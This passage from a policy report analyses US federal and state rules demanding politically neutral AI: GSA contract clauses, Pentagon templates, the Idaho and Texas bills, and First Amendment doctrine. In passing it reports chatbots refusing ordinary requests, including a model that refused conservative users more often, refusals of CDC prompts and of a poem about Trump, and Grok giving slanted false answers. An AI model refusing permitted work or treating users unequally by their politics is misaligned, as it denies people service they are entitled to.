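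They also argued that "ideological" has no clear limits. They wrote that its dictionary meaning would cover Trump's own "America First" platform and even free speech and due process. GSA also did not define DEI, although the law requires some practices commonly grouped under that name. For instance, a vendor that checked whether a model's recommendations disadvantaged Black applicants might be complying with civil rights law and still worry about being accused of ideology. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* similarly argued, from the vendors' side, that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

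In the draft, the provision that vendors need not retrain their models applies to the ban on refusals, not to the neutrality rule. The civil rights groups were therefore mistaken when they wrote that it made the neutrality rule unenforceable.

### The June revision

GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause. Its revised draft, published on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), dropped the ban on refusals and the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. It instead allowed the government to use the commercially available features it needed for the work described in the contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, attributed the changes to industry criticism.

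But the neutrality rule became stricter. GSA deleted the reference to DEI, but it also deleted the phrase "commercial efforts", so contractors now had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles. The draft listed ways a contractor might introduce partisan judgements, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and system prompts. The government could keep its test methods secret unless it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

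Refusals could still cause trouble under this version. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their models handle politically and socially sensitive questions and to record government requests that commercial models decline, which they thought could later serve as evidence of the technical limits contractors faced. With the ban gone, a vendor could again satisfy the neutrality rule by refusing both sides.

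GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected to both principles in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that no current model can guarantee truthful answers, since all of them sometimes invent facts. It also called the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable, and asked GSA to use objective criteria or an established evaluation method instead.

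The coalition's other main complaint was that contractors could be held responsible for a model that another company developed. Many contractors build products on such a model. They can change the system prompt or the documents it consults, but neutrality depends largely on training that they cannot control or inspect. A contractor could follow every instruction about configuration and still owe decommissioning costs because of the underlying model. The draft also left the cap on those costs blank and set no period for fixing a violation, so bidders could not estimate the risk.

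Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported similar objections from large technology companies. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for how those models behave, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. Nvidia warned that the clause could exclude openly published models, because contractors would have to pass duties down to the publisher, and a publisher with no relationship to the government could not take them on.

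Government contractors have an interest in lighter duties, but groups without one also found the principles unworkable. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the principles. The four groups welcomed the end of the "all lawful purposes" requirement and supported the draft's data protections. They feared that officials free to choose their own tests for an undefined standard could press developers to adjust models to suit an administration's politics.

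### The clause that took effect in October

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. The clause still requires "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty.

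| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None allowed on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No sign of the ban's return |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a neutral, nonpartisan tool, with DEI named as a dogma | A duty to "ensure" neutrality, with DEI no longer named | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
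| Government's own tests | Allowed, with secret methods | Allowed, with methods revealed if the government penalises a vendor for bias | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

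A small change in wording may matter for refusals. The order requires models to "be truthful in responding to" factual questions. In the final clause, contractors must make reasonable efforts to design a model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Under a literal reading, a vendor that blocked every question about elections might violate the clause. The change may be only an accident of editing, since GSA had removed its explicit ban in June. The clause would not help someone who wanted a partisan poem or speech.

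Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause no longer lists the principles but still requires contractors to provide documents and testing methods related to them on request. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that increases bias in a model's outputs. The term "unsolicited ideological content" presumably preserves part of the order's exception, because a speech that a user asked for is not unsolicited. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know exactly what the term meant and that it could become a pretext for excluding vendors over particular content.

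Most of the critics Will interviewed still preferred the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and thought it reflected how unworkable they were, both technically and as contract terms. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the remaining words to "force the hand of a vendor", but would have less room to do so than before.

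Despite GSA's retreat, the order still requires agencies to put terms requiring compliance with the principles into new contracts for language models, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own neutrality clause. GSA has also not permanently settled the wording of its clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition rules for a whole category of contracts, with formal rulemaking to follow. The firm reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

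### The Pentagon's templates

The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that complying with the White House directives was mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, who oversees the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent the memo to the Army, Navy, Air Force and other parts of the department. The memo came more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies.

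Tenaglia attached three templates. The first helps the office that needs an AI product choose how much disclosure to require. The second lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides contract language for holding the winning bidder to the principles. Buyers can adapt all three to the context and risk of a purchase. Like M-26-04, the guidance notes that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does.

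The Pentagon was giving its buyers language to enforce the Unbiased AI Principles within a month of GSA cutting most of them from its own clause. A vendor that sells the same chatbot to the Pentagon, GSA and the Energy Department could face three different government descriptions of a neutral model.

### Whether agencies enforce the rules

Official texts are good evidence of the administration's stated reasons and its requirements for vendors, but much weaker evidence of what happens after a vendor signs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't "truth seeking and accurate" are "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any.

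Her main example was Grok, Musk's chatbot. A coalition that included her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned OMB that buying Grok violated the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that appeared to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform available to more than three million people. Hickok was an advocate in the dispute, and the complaint concerned false and slanted content, not refusals. Still, the Holocaust answers would have been an obvious first case if the government had applied the truth-seeking principle strictly.

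The timing of contracts explains some of the inaction. Hickok noted that most leading developers already had federal contracts when Vought issued his guidance. xAI's ran for 18 months from September 2025, so agencies might not have to add the new terms until they extended it in 2027. They were allowed to add the terms sooner where practicable, and Hickok thought they should have reviewed every contract at once.

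The financial penalties may also be too small to matter to a large developer. xAI charged $0.42 per agency for Grok, and OpenAI had a $1 contract that ran until August 2026, so withholding payment would have little effect. If GSA's 25% cap applied to a $0.42 order, the vendor would owe at most about ten cents in decommissioning costs. Losing access to federal users, or the embarrassment of an official finding of bias, would be a much stronger threat.

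The government cut off Anthropic, a major vendor, over a disagreement about how the Pentagon could use the company's model, not because an agency had found the model biased. The case is therefore little evidence of how agencies apply the neutrality rules, though it may have made other vendors more eager to please the government.

Outsiders would find it hard to learn of any enforcement under the principles themselves. Neither M-26-04 nor the Energy Department's letter requires agencies to publish vendors' bias tests, users' reports of violations, or decisions to reject a model. An agency could privately ask a vendor to change its chatbot's answers, and the vendor could comply long before anyone considered ending the contract. A count of terminated contracts would miss such influence. The public also has little information about the versions of chatbots that agencies use.

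## State bills and bills in Congress

Lawmakers in Idaho, Texas and Congress have tried to write rules against political bias in AI into statutes, which a later president could not revoke alone. None of those rules has become law. Idaho's bill stalled in the state Senate. Texas passed a broad AI law, but only after lawmakers removed a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination". Two House bills based on Trump's order have not advanced since their sponsors introduced them.

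### Idaho's bill and the website that prompted it

In the summer of 2025, a resident told John Shirts, a Republican state representative in Idaho, that the state's Department of Correction was paying about $1 million a year to Recidiviz, which makes a criminal-justice data platform. Shirts looked up the company and found a web page on diversity, equity and inclusion that called equity "core" to the firm's mission and described training on implicit bias, a staff book club and a holiday for Juneteenth. He told a House committee that this did not fit Idaho's values, according to StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government*. He was objecting to how the vendor described itself rather than to anything a chatbot had written or refused to write.

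Shirts responded with House Bill 687, which would have allowed state agencies to buy or use only language models "developed and implemented" in line with truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, the two principles in Trump's order. StateScoop's *Banning ‘woke’ AI in Idaho* described the bill as unique among the states. The bill went further than the federal rules by covering use as well as purchase. Shirts said he did not want agencies using a biased model "even if it's free", whereas the White House budget office had exempted free open-source models.

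The bill also named far more disfavoured ideas than the order does. Its list of more than two dozen includes microaggressions, settler colonialism, social justice, patriarchy, queer theory, neopronouns and allyship, and ends with "any other related formulation of these tenets or concepts". It also includes disparate impact, a term from civil rights law for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A model that helps an agency check a benefits rule for such effects has to discuss the idea, so vendors would have needed to know when discussing a concept counts as promoting it.

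Even if Idaho had enforced the bill strictly, it would not have affected most of the Recidiviz contract. The bill covered language models, and both the department and the company told StateScoop that most of the Recidiviz tools in Idaho don't use AI. Probation officers supervise 80 to 90 people each on average, and one current project alerts them when someone is due for a home check. The department had looked for another supplier and found none.

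Shirts described the bill partly as a way for the state to end a contract if it later discovered that the vendor had "DEI in their AI code", and to charge the vendor for the cost of switching. By then, Recidiviz had taken down the page that bothered him. The company did not explain why, and it may have acted before it heard of his inquiries, so the removal is weak evidence that he influenced the company.

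### Legislators' questions about checking compliance

The *House Environment, Energy & Technology Committee Minutes* (2026) record that members at the hearing on 24 February 2026 asked about monitoring, verification, industry standards and how a contract could guarantee neutrality. The most pointed questions came from Shirts's fellow Republicans. Ben Fuhriman asked how an agency would know whether a model met the two principles, and what it should do if the model's developer changed owners or algorithms. Steve Tanner doubted "the knowability" of DEI in a language model and asked whether the industry had a standard for measuring it. On another occasion, David Leavitt asked how the state could inspect a model whose developer kept its code secret.

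Shirts had few answers. He told Fuhriman that the contracting process would take care of the problem, told Tanner that he didn't pretend any bill would "solve everything", and told Leavitt, "I don't foresee that as a problem."

Leavitt's question is the easiest of the three, since an agency can run a paired-prompt test without seeing any code. Fuhriman's is harder because the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. Tanner's is the hardest because an agency can't test an answer for "DEI" until someone decides what counts as DEI and how much is too much. The bill's list names the subject matter but sets no threshold.

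The committee endorsed the bill by voice vote. The House passed it on 2 March by 56 votes to 11, with three members absent, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 687* (2026) page. Fuhriman and Tanner voted for it despite their doubts, and Leavitt voted against. The next day the bill went to the Senate State Affairs Committee, where it remained when the Legislature adjourned for the year.

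Critics outside the legislature worried about how agencies would respond to a rule they could not apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who later welcomed the narrower GSA clause, noted that the bill would take effect immediately and guessed that many agencies would ban staff from using any AI for fear of violating it. He also expected rejected vendors to sue, and thought agencies would struggle to defend their choices without a clear technical criterion. Idaho has less technical and purchasing expertise than the federal government, which had left much of the detail to individual agencies.

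The bill also had opponents on the free-market right. In *Can government mandate “unbiased AI”?*, the Mountain States Policy Center, a think tank, called the goal reasonable but the standards vague. It argued that large technology companies could pay lawyers to interpret the rules while start-ups would stop selling to Idaho, so a bill prompted partly by distrust of big technology companies might protect them from competition. It also objected to making vendors disclose in detail how they developed and trained their models. The federal guidance calls for much less disclosure at its minimum level.

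The center wanted the state to judge how a tool behaves in use. That would be a better basis for a neutrality rule than a company's training methods or website, since developers can make a chatbot refuse one side's requests more often than the other's without intending to. Idaho would still have had to choose which behaviour to measure.

### Texas's ban on political viewpoint discrimination

Texas legislators considered a political ban that would cover private companies as well as government. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced an AI bill that borrowed heavily from a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Free-market groups attacked it as a "blue-state model". In March 2025 he replaced it with House Bill 149, which dropped most of the duties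 taken from Colorado and added the political ban, according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. He had earlier cited "censorship concerns" among his reasons for regulating AI.

The introduced version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* would have barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally resulted in political viewpoint discrimination. It defined this as intentionally limiting a person's ability to speak, or to receive someone else's speech, "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation". A separate rule would have barred online platforms from using AI to block, demonetize, "de-boost" or otherwise penalize users for their political speech, with exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and breaches of intellectual property.

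The definition fits social media moderation much better than chatbots. ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Trump would probably not have broken the ban, because it depended on the subject of the poem, not the beliefs of the person asking, and people at OpenAI said it was unintentional. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's text counts as the expression of "another person". A user could reply that the poem was meant to express their own views, but would still have had to prove OpenAI's intent.

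Refusals that vary with the user's politics come closer to meeting the definition. In a controlled test, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservative users more often than liberal ones, but the test does not show whether Anthropic wanted that result.

Companies might have had more to fear from an investigation than from losing in court. Under the bill, a consumer could complain through the attorney general's website, and the attorney general could then demand from the company a summary of its system's training data, performance measures and known limitations. A complaint about a one-sided refusal would have been enough to start that process. Missouri's attorney general sought similar material from four companies a few months later, but had to rely on a general consumer-protection law.

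Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, called the political provisions "surprising and disappointing" because the Supreme Court had more or less rejected similar rules for social media in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the rewritten bill as a whole but said that its rules on content moderation "still raise some red flags". Thierer's doubts are harder to attribute to partisanship, since he wanted Texas to move closer to the Trump administration's approach to AI.

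The legislature removed the ban before final passage. The table compares the introduced bill with the enacted *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025).

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Enacted, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political viewpoint discrimination | Defined and banned | No definition or ban |
| Platforms' use of AI against users' political speech | Banned, with exceptions | No such rule |
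| Individual rights | No intentional infringement of free association or of the ability to express beliefs | No AI system built with the "sole intent" of impairing rights under the US Constitution |
| Protected groups, such as races and religions | Intentional unlawful discrimination banned | Intentional unlawful discrimination banned |
| State AI council's work on tools designed to censor users | "Investigate and evaluate" | "Evaluate" |
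| Largest penalty for a single violation | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The surviving clause on constitutional rights offers little help to a user with a political complaint, because it covers only products built for the sole purpose of impairing someone's rights, and companies rarely build those. Under the law, the clause does not create or expand any constitutional right, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Both versions also rule out any reading that would burden free speech. That rule was hard to reconcile with the ban in the first version, because forcing a developer to produce political text could burden the developer's speech.

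The council can still study whether technology companies use AI to censor people and can report to the legislature, but it cannot issue binding rules.

The House passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 in April 2025, the Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0 in May, and the House accepted the amendments by 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. The large majorities suggest that few legislators thought the political ban essential by the end, although the votes do not show why it was removed. According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, Thierer still considered the final text an "excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech" and predicted a court challenge.

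### Bills in Congress based on Trump's order

Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, introduced the simplest federal bill 13 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Apart from its heading, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4873* (2025) is a single sentence giving the order "the force and effect of law". In a statement quoted by Mid Bay News, Patronis said that AI designers must "remove Leftwing biases from their algorithm" or give up federal contracts. He did not mention right-wing bias, which the order also covers.

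Harriet Hageman's FAIR Act followed on 11 September 2025, and she promoted it with Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5315* (2025) copies the order's two principles almost word for word, including the reference to DEI, and forbids agencies to buy language models not developed according to them. It leaves out the rest of the order, including the provisions on technical limits, complying through disclosure and decommissioning costs, which Patronis's bill would make law. It also does not specify who decides whether a model complies or what happens if it doesn't, so an agency could treat it as a strict ban or accept a vendor's assurance and carry on as before.

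Either bill would make the policy more durable, because only Congress can repeal a statute. A statute would also have made it harder for GSA to drop most of the principles from its contract clause, as the agency did in September 2026 even though the order was in force.

The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action on either bill after its introduction. It lists five Republican cosponsors and no Democrats for Patronis's bill, formally the *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025), and one Republican cosponsor for Hageman's bill, the *Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization (FAIR) Act of 2025* (2025).

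Both bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, so Republicans who reintroduce the bills will need cooperation from a Democratic majority that has shown no interest in them. Members of Congress could still attach the principles to a spending or defence bill before the year ends, but that looks unlikely because the bills have so few supporters. If both bills fail, little would change while Trump is president, because his order would still bind agencies.

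### Senator Blackburn's audits

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has proposed requiring every provider of a "high-risk" AI system to hire an independent auditor each year to look for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). She justified the audits by "the consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures demonstrated by AI systems", as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, though they would cover bias against either side. Her plan would also limit which models federal agencies may buy.

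An outside audit would fix one weakness of the current federal rules, which largely let vendors test themselves. But auditors would face the problem Tanner raised in Idaho, because there is no agreed standard for political neutrality. Depending on how "high-risk" is defined, the audits could also miss the general-purpose chatbots that people complain about. Laws modelled on Colorado's use the term for systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing or health care.

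The audits are a small part of Blackburn's proposal, which would also let people sue AI developers over defective products, end the legal protection that Section 230 gives online platforms, and require companies to give staff yearly ethics training. Her plan, too, would have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats might then take up the product-liability rules, but they have less reason to adopt audits that she presents as a remedy for bias against conservatives.

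### Laws and pressure in the other direction

Colorado's 2024 law, the original model for Capriglione's bill, came from nearly the opposite concern, its supporters' fear that AI systems would treat people worse because of race, sex or disability. Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced similar bills in 2025, but Pluribus News reported that efforts to pass them outside Colorado had failed by the end of May.

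These laws cover decisions about people, not a chatbot's political answers, so a company could in principle obey both kinds of law. It could check a hiring tool for unequal results and still train its chatbot to help Republicans and Democrats equally. The two would conflict if an official treated the check as a sign of ideology, and Idaho's bill supported that interpretation by listing disparate impact among the suspect concepts. Texas took a middle course, banning intentional discrimination against protected groups but specifying that disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent.

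The White House has discouraged some states from regulating AI at all. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a 2026 bill on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. The administration opposed this safety bill from its own party in a conservative state, although it wants federal agencies to police the political content of the models they buy. When Abbott signed House Bill 149 in Texas, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if the ban passed.

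### What most AI laws and lawsuits are about

Political bias is a minor subject in American AI legislation. Idaho's Senate State Affairs Committee never sent House Bill 687 to a vote, but in the same session the Legislature enacted measures on AI in education, on video voyeurism and synthetic media, and on the safety of conversational AI. The committee sponsored the conversational AI measure.

That law, the Conversational AI Safety Act, passed the House by 54 votes to 12, close to House Bill 687's margin. It requires companies that run chatbots to offer account and privacy tools for children and their parents. From July 2027 the attorney general can seek penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per company, or actual damages if those are higher, according to PolicyRisk's *Idaho S 1297* (2026). The law is much easier to enforce than House Bill 687 would have been, because an official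 can check whether a chatbot has parental controls without deciding what counts as a neutral answer. It also does not hold model developers liable for violations by other companies' chatbots.

Texas has enacted a law with similar priorities. It forbids AI systems that intentionally encourage suicide, violence or crime, and chatbots that describe sexual conduct while posing as a child. It also bars government agencies from giving people "social scores" that could lead to unjustified treatment.

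In the autumn of 2026, the AI debate in Washington was mostly about safety. Senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models.

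State officials have likewise taken stronger action over safety than over politics. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, it could halt the company's main line of research. Missouri's letters about chatbots' ranking of Trump did not lead to a lawsuit.

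## Legal limits on government demands for neutrality

No American court appears to have decided whether the government may require a chatbot to be politically neutral. The answer would depend largely on the government's role. Under the First Amendment, officials are fairly free to choose what they buy but have far less freedom to regulate what a company says to the public. They may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change, but they may not threaten it to obtain a change they could not lawfully order.

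Trump's order and the contract clauses that followed set terms for what the government buys, as Idaho's bill would have done. Texas's proposed ban on political viewpoint discrimination was regulation, because it would have applied to companies whether or not they sold anything to the state. Missouri's letters about how chatbots ranked presidents were informal pressure, backed by a threat to use the state's consumer-protection law. An agency that dislikes a chatbot's ranking can usually buy another chatbot, but a state that fined the developer for the same ranking would probably lose in court.

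### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The argument that neutrality demands are unconstitutional has three premises: a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a duty of neutrality changes that speech, and the duty favours a viewpoint.

The closest Supreme Court precedent on whether a chatbot's answers are speech is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had forbidden large social media platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted moderation in other ways. The Court sent both cases back without finally striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But five justices explained that a platform selecting and arranging posts for a feed makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, and that Texas could not override those choices in order to give users a more balanced mix of opinions.

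A chatbot developer arguably has a stronger First Amendment claim than a social network, since its own product composes the text. The developer also writes the guidelines for raters and decides which requests the model should refuse. But nobody at the company chooses the words of any particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar difficulty in *Moody*, asking whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what qualifies. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, asked whether decisions that an algorithm's programmers don't understand are as expressive as human ones.

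Developers' own explanations can weaken their case. OpenAI called unintended political biases "bugs, not features", which makes it hard to defend such biases as editorial judgements. The company could still defend its right to write its own guidelines and correct its own mistakes without government supervision.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter a great deal in a political case, because a law that limits a chatbot's answers limits what people can read, even if the answers are nobody's speech.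 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Three prominent cases of 2026, two brought by Musk's xAI and one by Anthropic, have not settled the question either.

### How a neutrality duty changes speech, and whom it favours

Texas's ban could have made a developer produce political text it had decided not to produce. The Supreme Court has rejected comparable duties. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it held that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) suggests that developers could base an argument on *303 Creative*, since language models are "in a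 sense built out of expression", but takes no position on whether the argument would succeed.

Supporters of a neutrality duty can reply that a chatbot helps users express their own views. Few readers of a user's poem about Trump would think that OpenAI was praising him. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court allowed Congress to make law schools give military recruiters the same access as other employers, partly because nobody would think the schools were endorsing military policy. But writing a poem is much closer to speech than letting a recruiter use a room. The *Moody* majority also wrote that platforms keep their protection even if nobody would attribute a user's post to them.

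The reply works better for refusals that depend on who is asking. Suppose a chatbot explains a tax bill to Democrats but declines to explain it to Republicans. A rule against this would require the developer to give Republicans the explanation it already gives Democrats, without producing any new message. That resembles an ordinary ban on discrimination by a business, and the ruling in *303 Creative* depended on the designer's objection to a message, not to a type of customer. Texas's definition, which covered limits based on a person's beliefs, came closer to this kind of rule than its critics acknowledged. The Texas ban would have been most vulnerable if officials had used it to demand particular content or to control what platforms did with users' posts.

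NetChoice, the trade group that had challenged the earlier Texas social media law, opposed the bill. It told a House committee that the bill tried to "re-litigate" content moderation based on viewpoint. It also warned that an unclear definition of intent could make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted.

Disclosure rules interfere less with a chatbot's answers, and courts generally give governments more room to require factual statements about a product than to dictate its political content. California requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their generative AI training data. xAI challenged the law on First Amendment and other grounds, but a federal court refused to block it while the case continued, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The ruling was preliminary and xAI could appeal, but it is a modestly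 good sign for rules that make developers describe their models. It has little bearing on rules dictating what a chatbot writes about a president.

Evidence that the demands favour one viewpoint is strongest for the earliest federal texts and for Missouri. Trump's order names only one dogma, a progressive one. According to Brookings, in its AI plan the administration told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks. Missouri's attorney general objected only to rankings that put Trump last. The Energy Department's clause and GSA's final clause single out no ideology, so a challenger would have to show that officials apply them unevenly.

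Critics of a regulation may not need to prove that the government favours one side, because a sincere attempt at balance can also violate the First Amendment. Texas defended its social media law as a way to give users a fairer mix of views, and the *Moody* majority rejected that purpose. Favouritism matters more in disputes over government purchasing, since the government may ordinarily specify the content of what it buys.

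### What the government may demand as a customer

An agency that commissions a training manual can decide what goes in it. It can likewise commission a chatbot that gives neutral answers about tax policy, and when that chatbot answers the public on the agency's behalf, the government is arguably speaking for itself. The federal order leaves developers free to say what they like in products they sell to everyone else, so Brookings is too quick to call it "a limitation of free speech and a violation of the First Amendment".

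Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a contract or grant to control what the recipient says outside the programme it is paying for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government stop doctors in federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, because the doctors could still do so outside those projects. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV must adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, because a group could not adopt that policy in its funded work and disown it in the rest.

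The purchasing rules look more like the family-planning rules if a developer can sell the government a separate version of its model, and at least one developer has done so. Anthropic has supplied "Claude Gov" to national security users since March 2025. Other agencies might also want special terms, because the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That arrangement did not require anyone to change their public speech.

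This defence is weaker when a company has only one model. A large developer can maintain a separate federal version, but a start-up might have to retrain the product it sells to everybody. Previous cases do not clearly settle whether a court should treat that as an ordinary business decision, since no rule forbids a second version, or as evidence that the condition reaches further than the government admits.

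The defence fails if an agency rejects a suitable product because of what the company says elsewhere. If Idaho had ended its contract with Recidiviz over the company's web page on diversity, the state would have punished Recidiviz for its speech, even if the software worked as ordered. In Anthropic's case, Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Anthropic* (2026) similarly accused the government of imposing unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracts.

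Vague wording is a less serious problem in a government purchase than in a law. Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning that vague laws invite arbitrary power, which Brookings cites, concerned a criminal sentencing law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld an instruction to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants, reasoning that imprecision matters less when the government acts as a patron. But it added that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. If agencies found violations only in left-leaning models and ignored comparable ones in Grok, a rejected vendor would have a much stronger claim than one based on the order's wording alone.

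### Missouri's letters and the charge of deception

The Supreme Court considered pressure like Missouri's in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official violates the First Amendment when people could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and legal powers, whether the message mentioned consequences, and how the recipient understood it.

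Missouri's letters meet much of this test. Bailey, who sent them, could enforce the consumer-protection law he cited, and he warned Microsoft that it might lose a legal protection. He could answer that he was asking for information about possible fraud. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that his power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change what chatbots say about Trump. The developers would have a simpler case than the gun group had in one respect, because Missouri threatened the speakers themselves.

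A developer that receives a threatening letter would also avoid the problem of proving harm that defeated Missouri's suit in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because it is the direct target. A user whose chatbot becomes more flattering about Trump would have to prove that government pressure caused the change, and might never learn why the answers were different.

Governments can still legitimately use consumer law against genuine deception, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* notes that federal law against deceptive practices covers companies' claims about what their AI can do, and that the system cards they publish can serve as evidence. If a developer advertised that its chatbot refused Republicans and Democrats equally, but its own tests showed a large gap, a state could bring a plausible case. The federal purchasing rules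 may make such cases easier because they encourage vendors to put claims about bias in writing.

Bailey quoted no such claim in his letter to Microsoft. Evelyn Douek of Stanford told Platformer that calling a list fraudulent because Trump was not at the top was "performatively ridiculous". Montana's letter had a slightly better basis because Google had promised accuracy. xAI would be a more natural target for a legal claim about neutrality because it advertises its lack of bias, but readers' belief that Grok is slanted would not by itself prove the advertising false.

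Companies may give in to government demands even when they have a good legal position. Douek observed that the formal rule doesn't matter much if companies have political reasons to appease officials. Suing Missouri would have been expensive and lost them goodwill, whereas quietly adjusting a model might have little downside.

### Colorado's law and xAI's challenge

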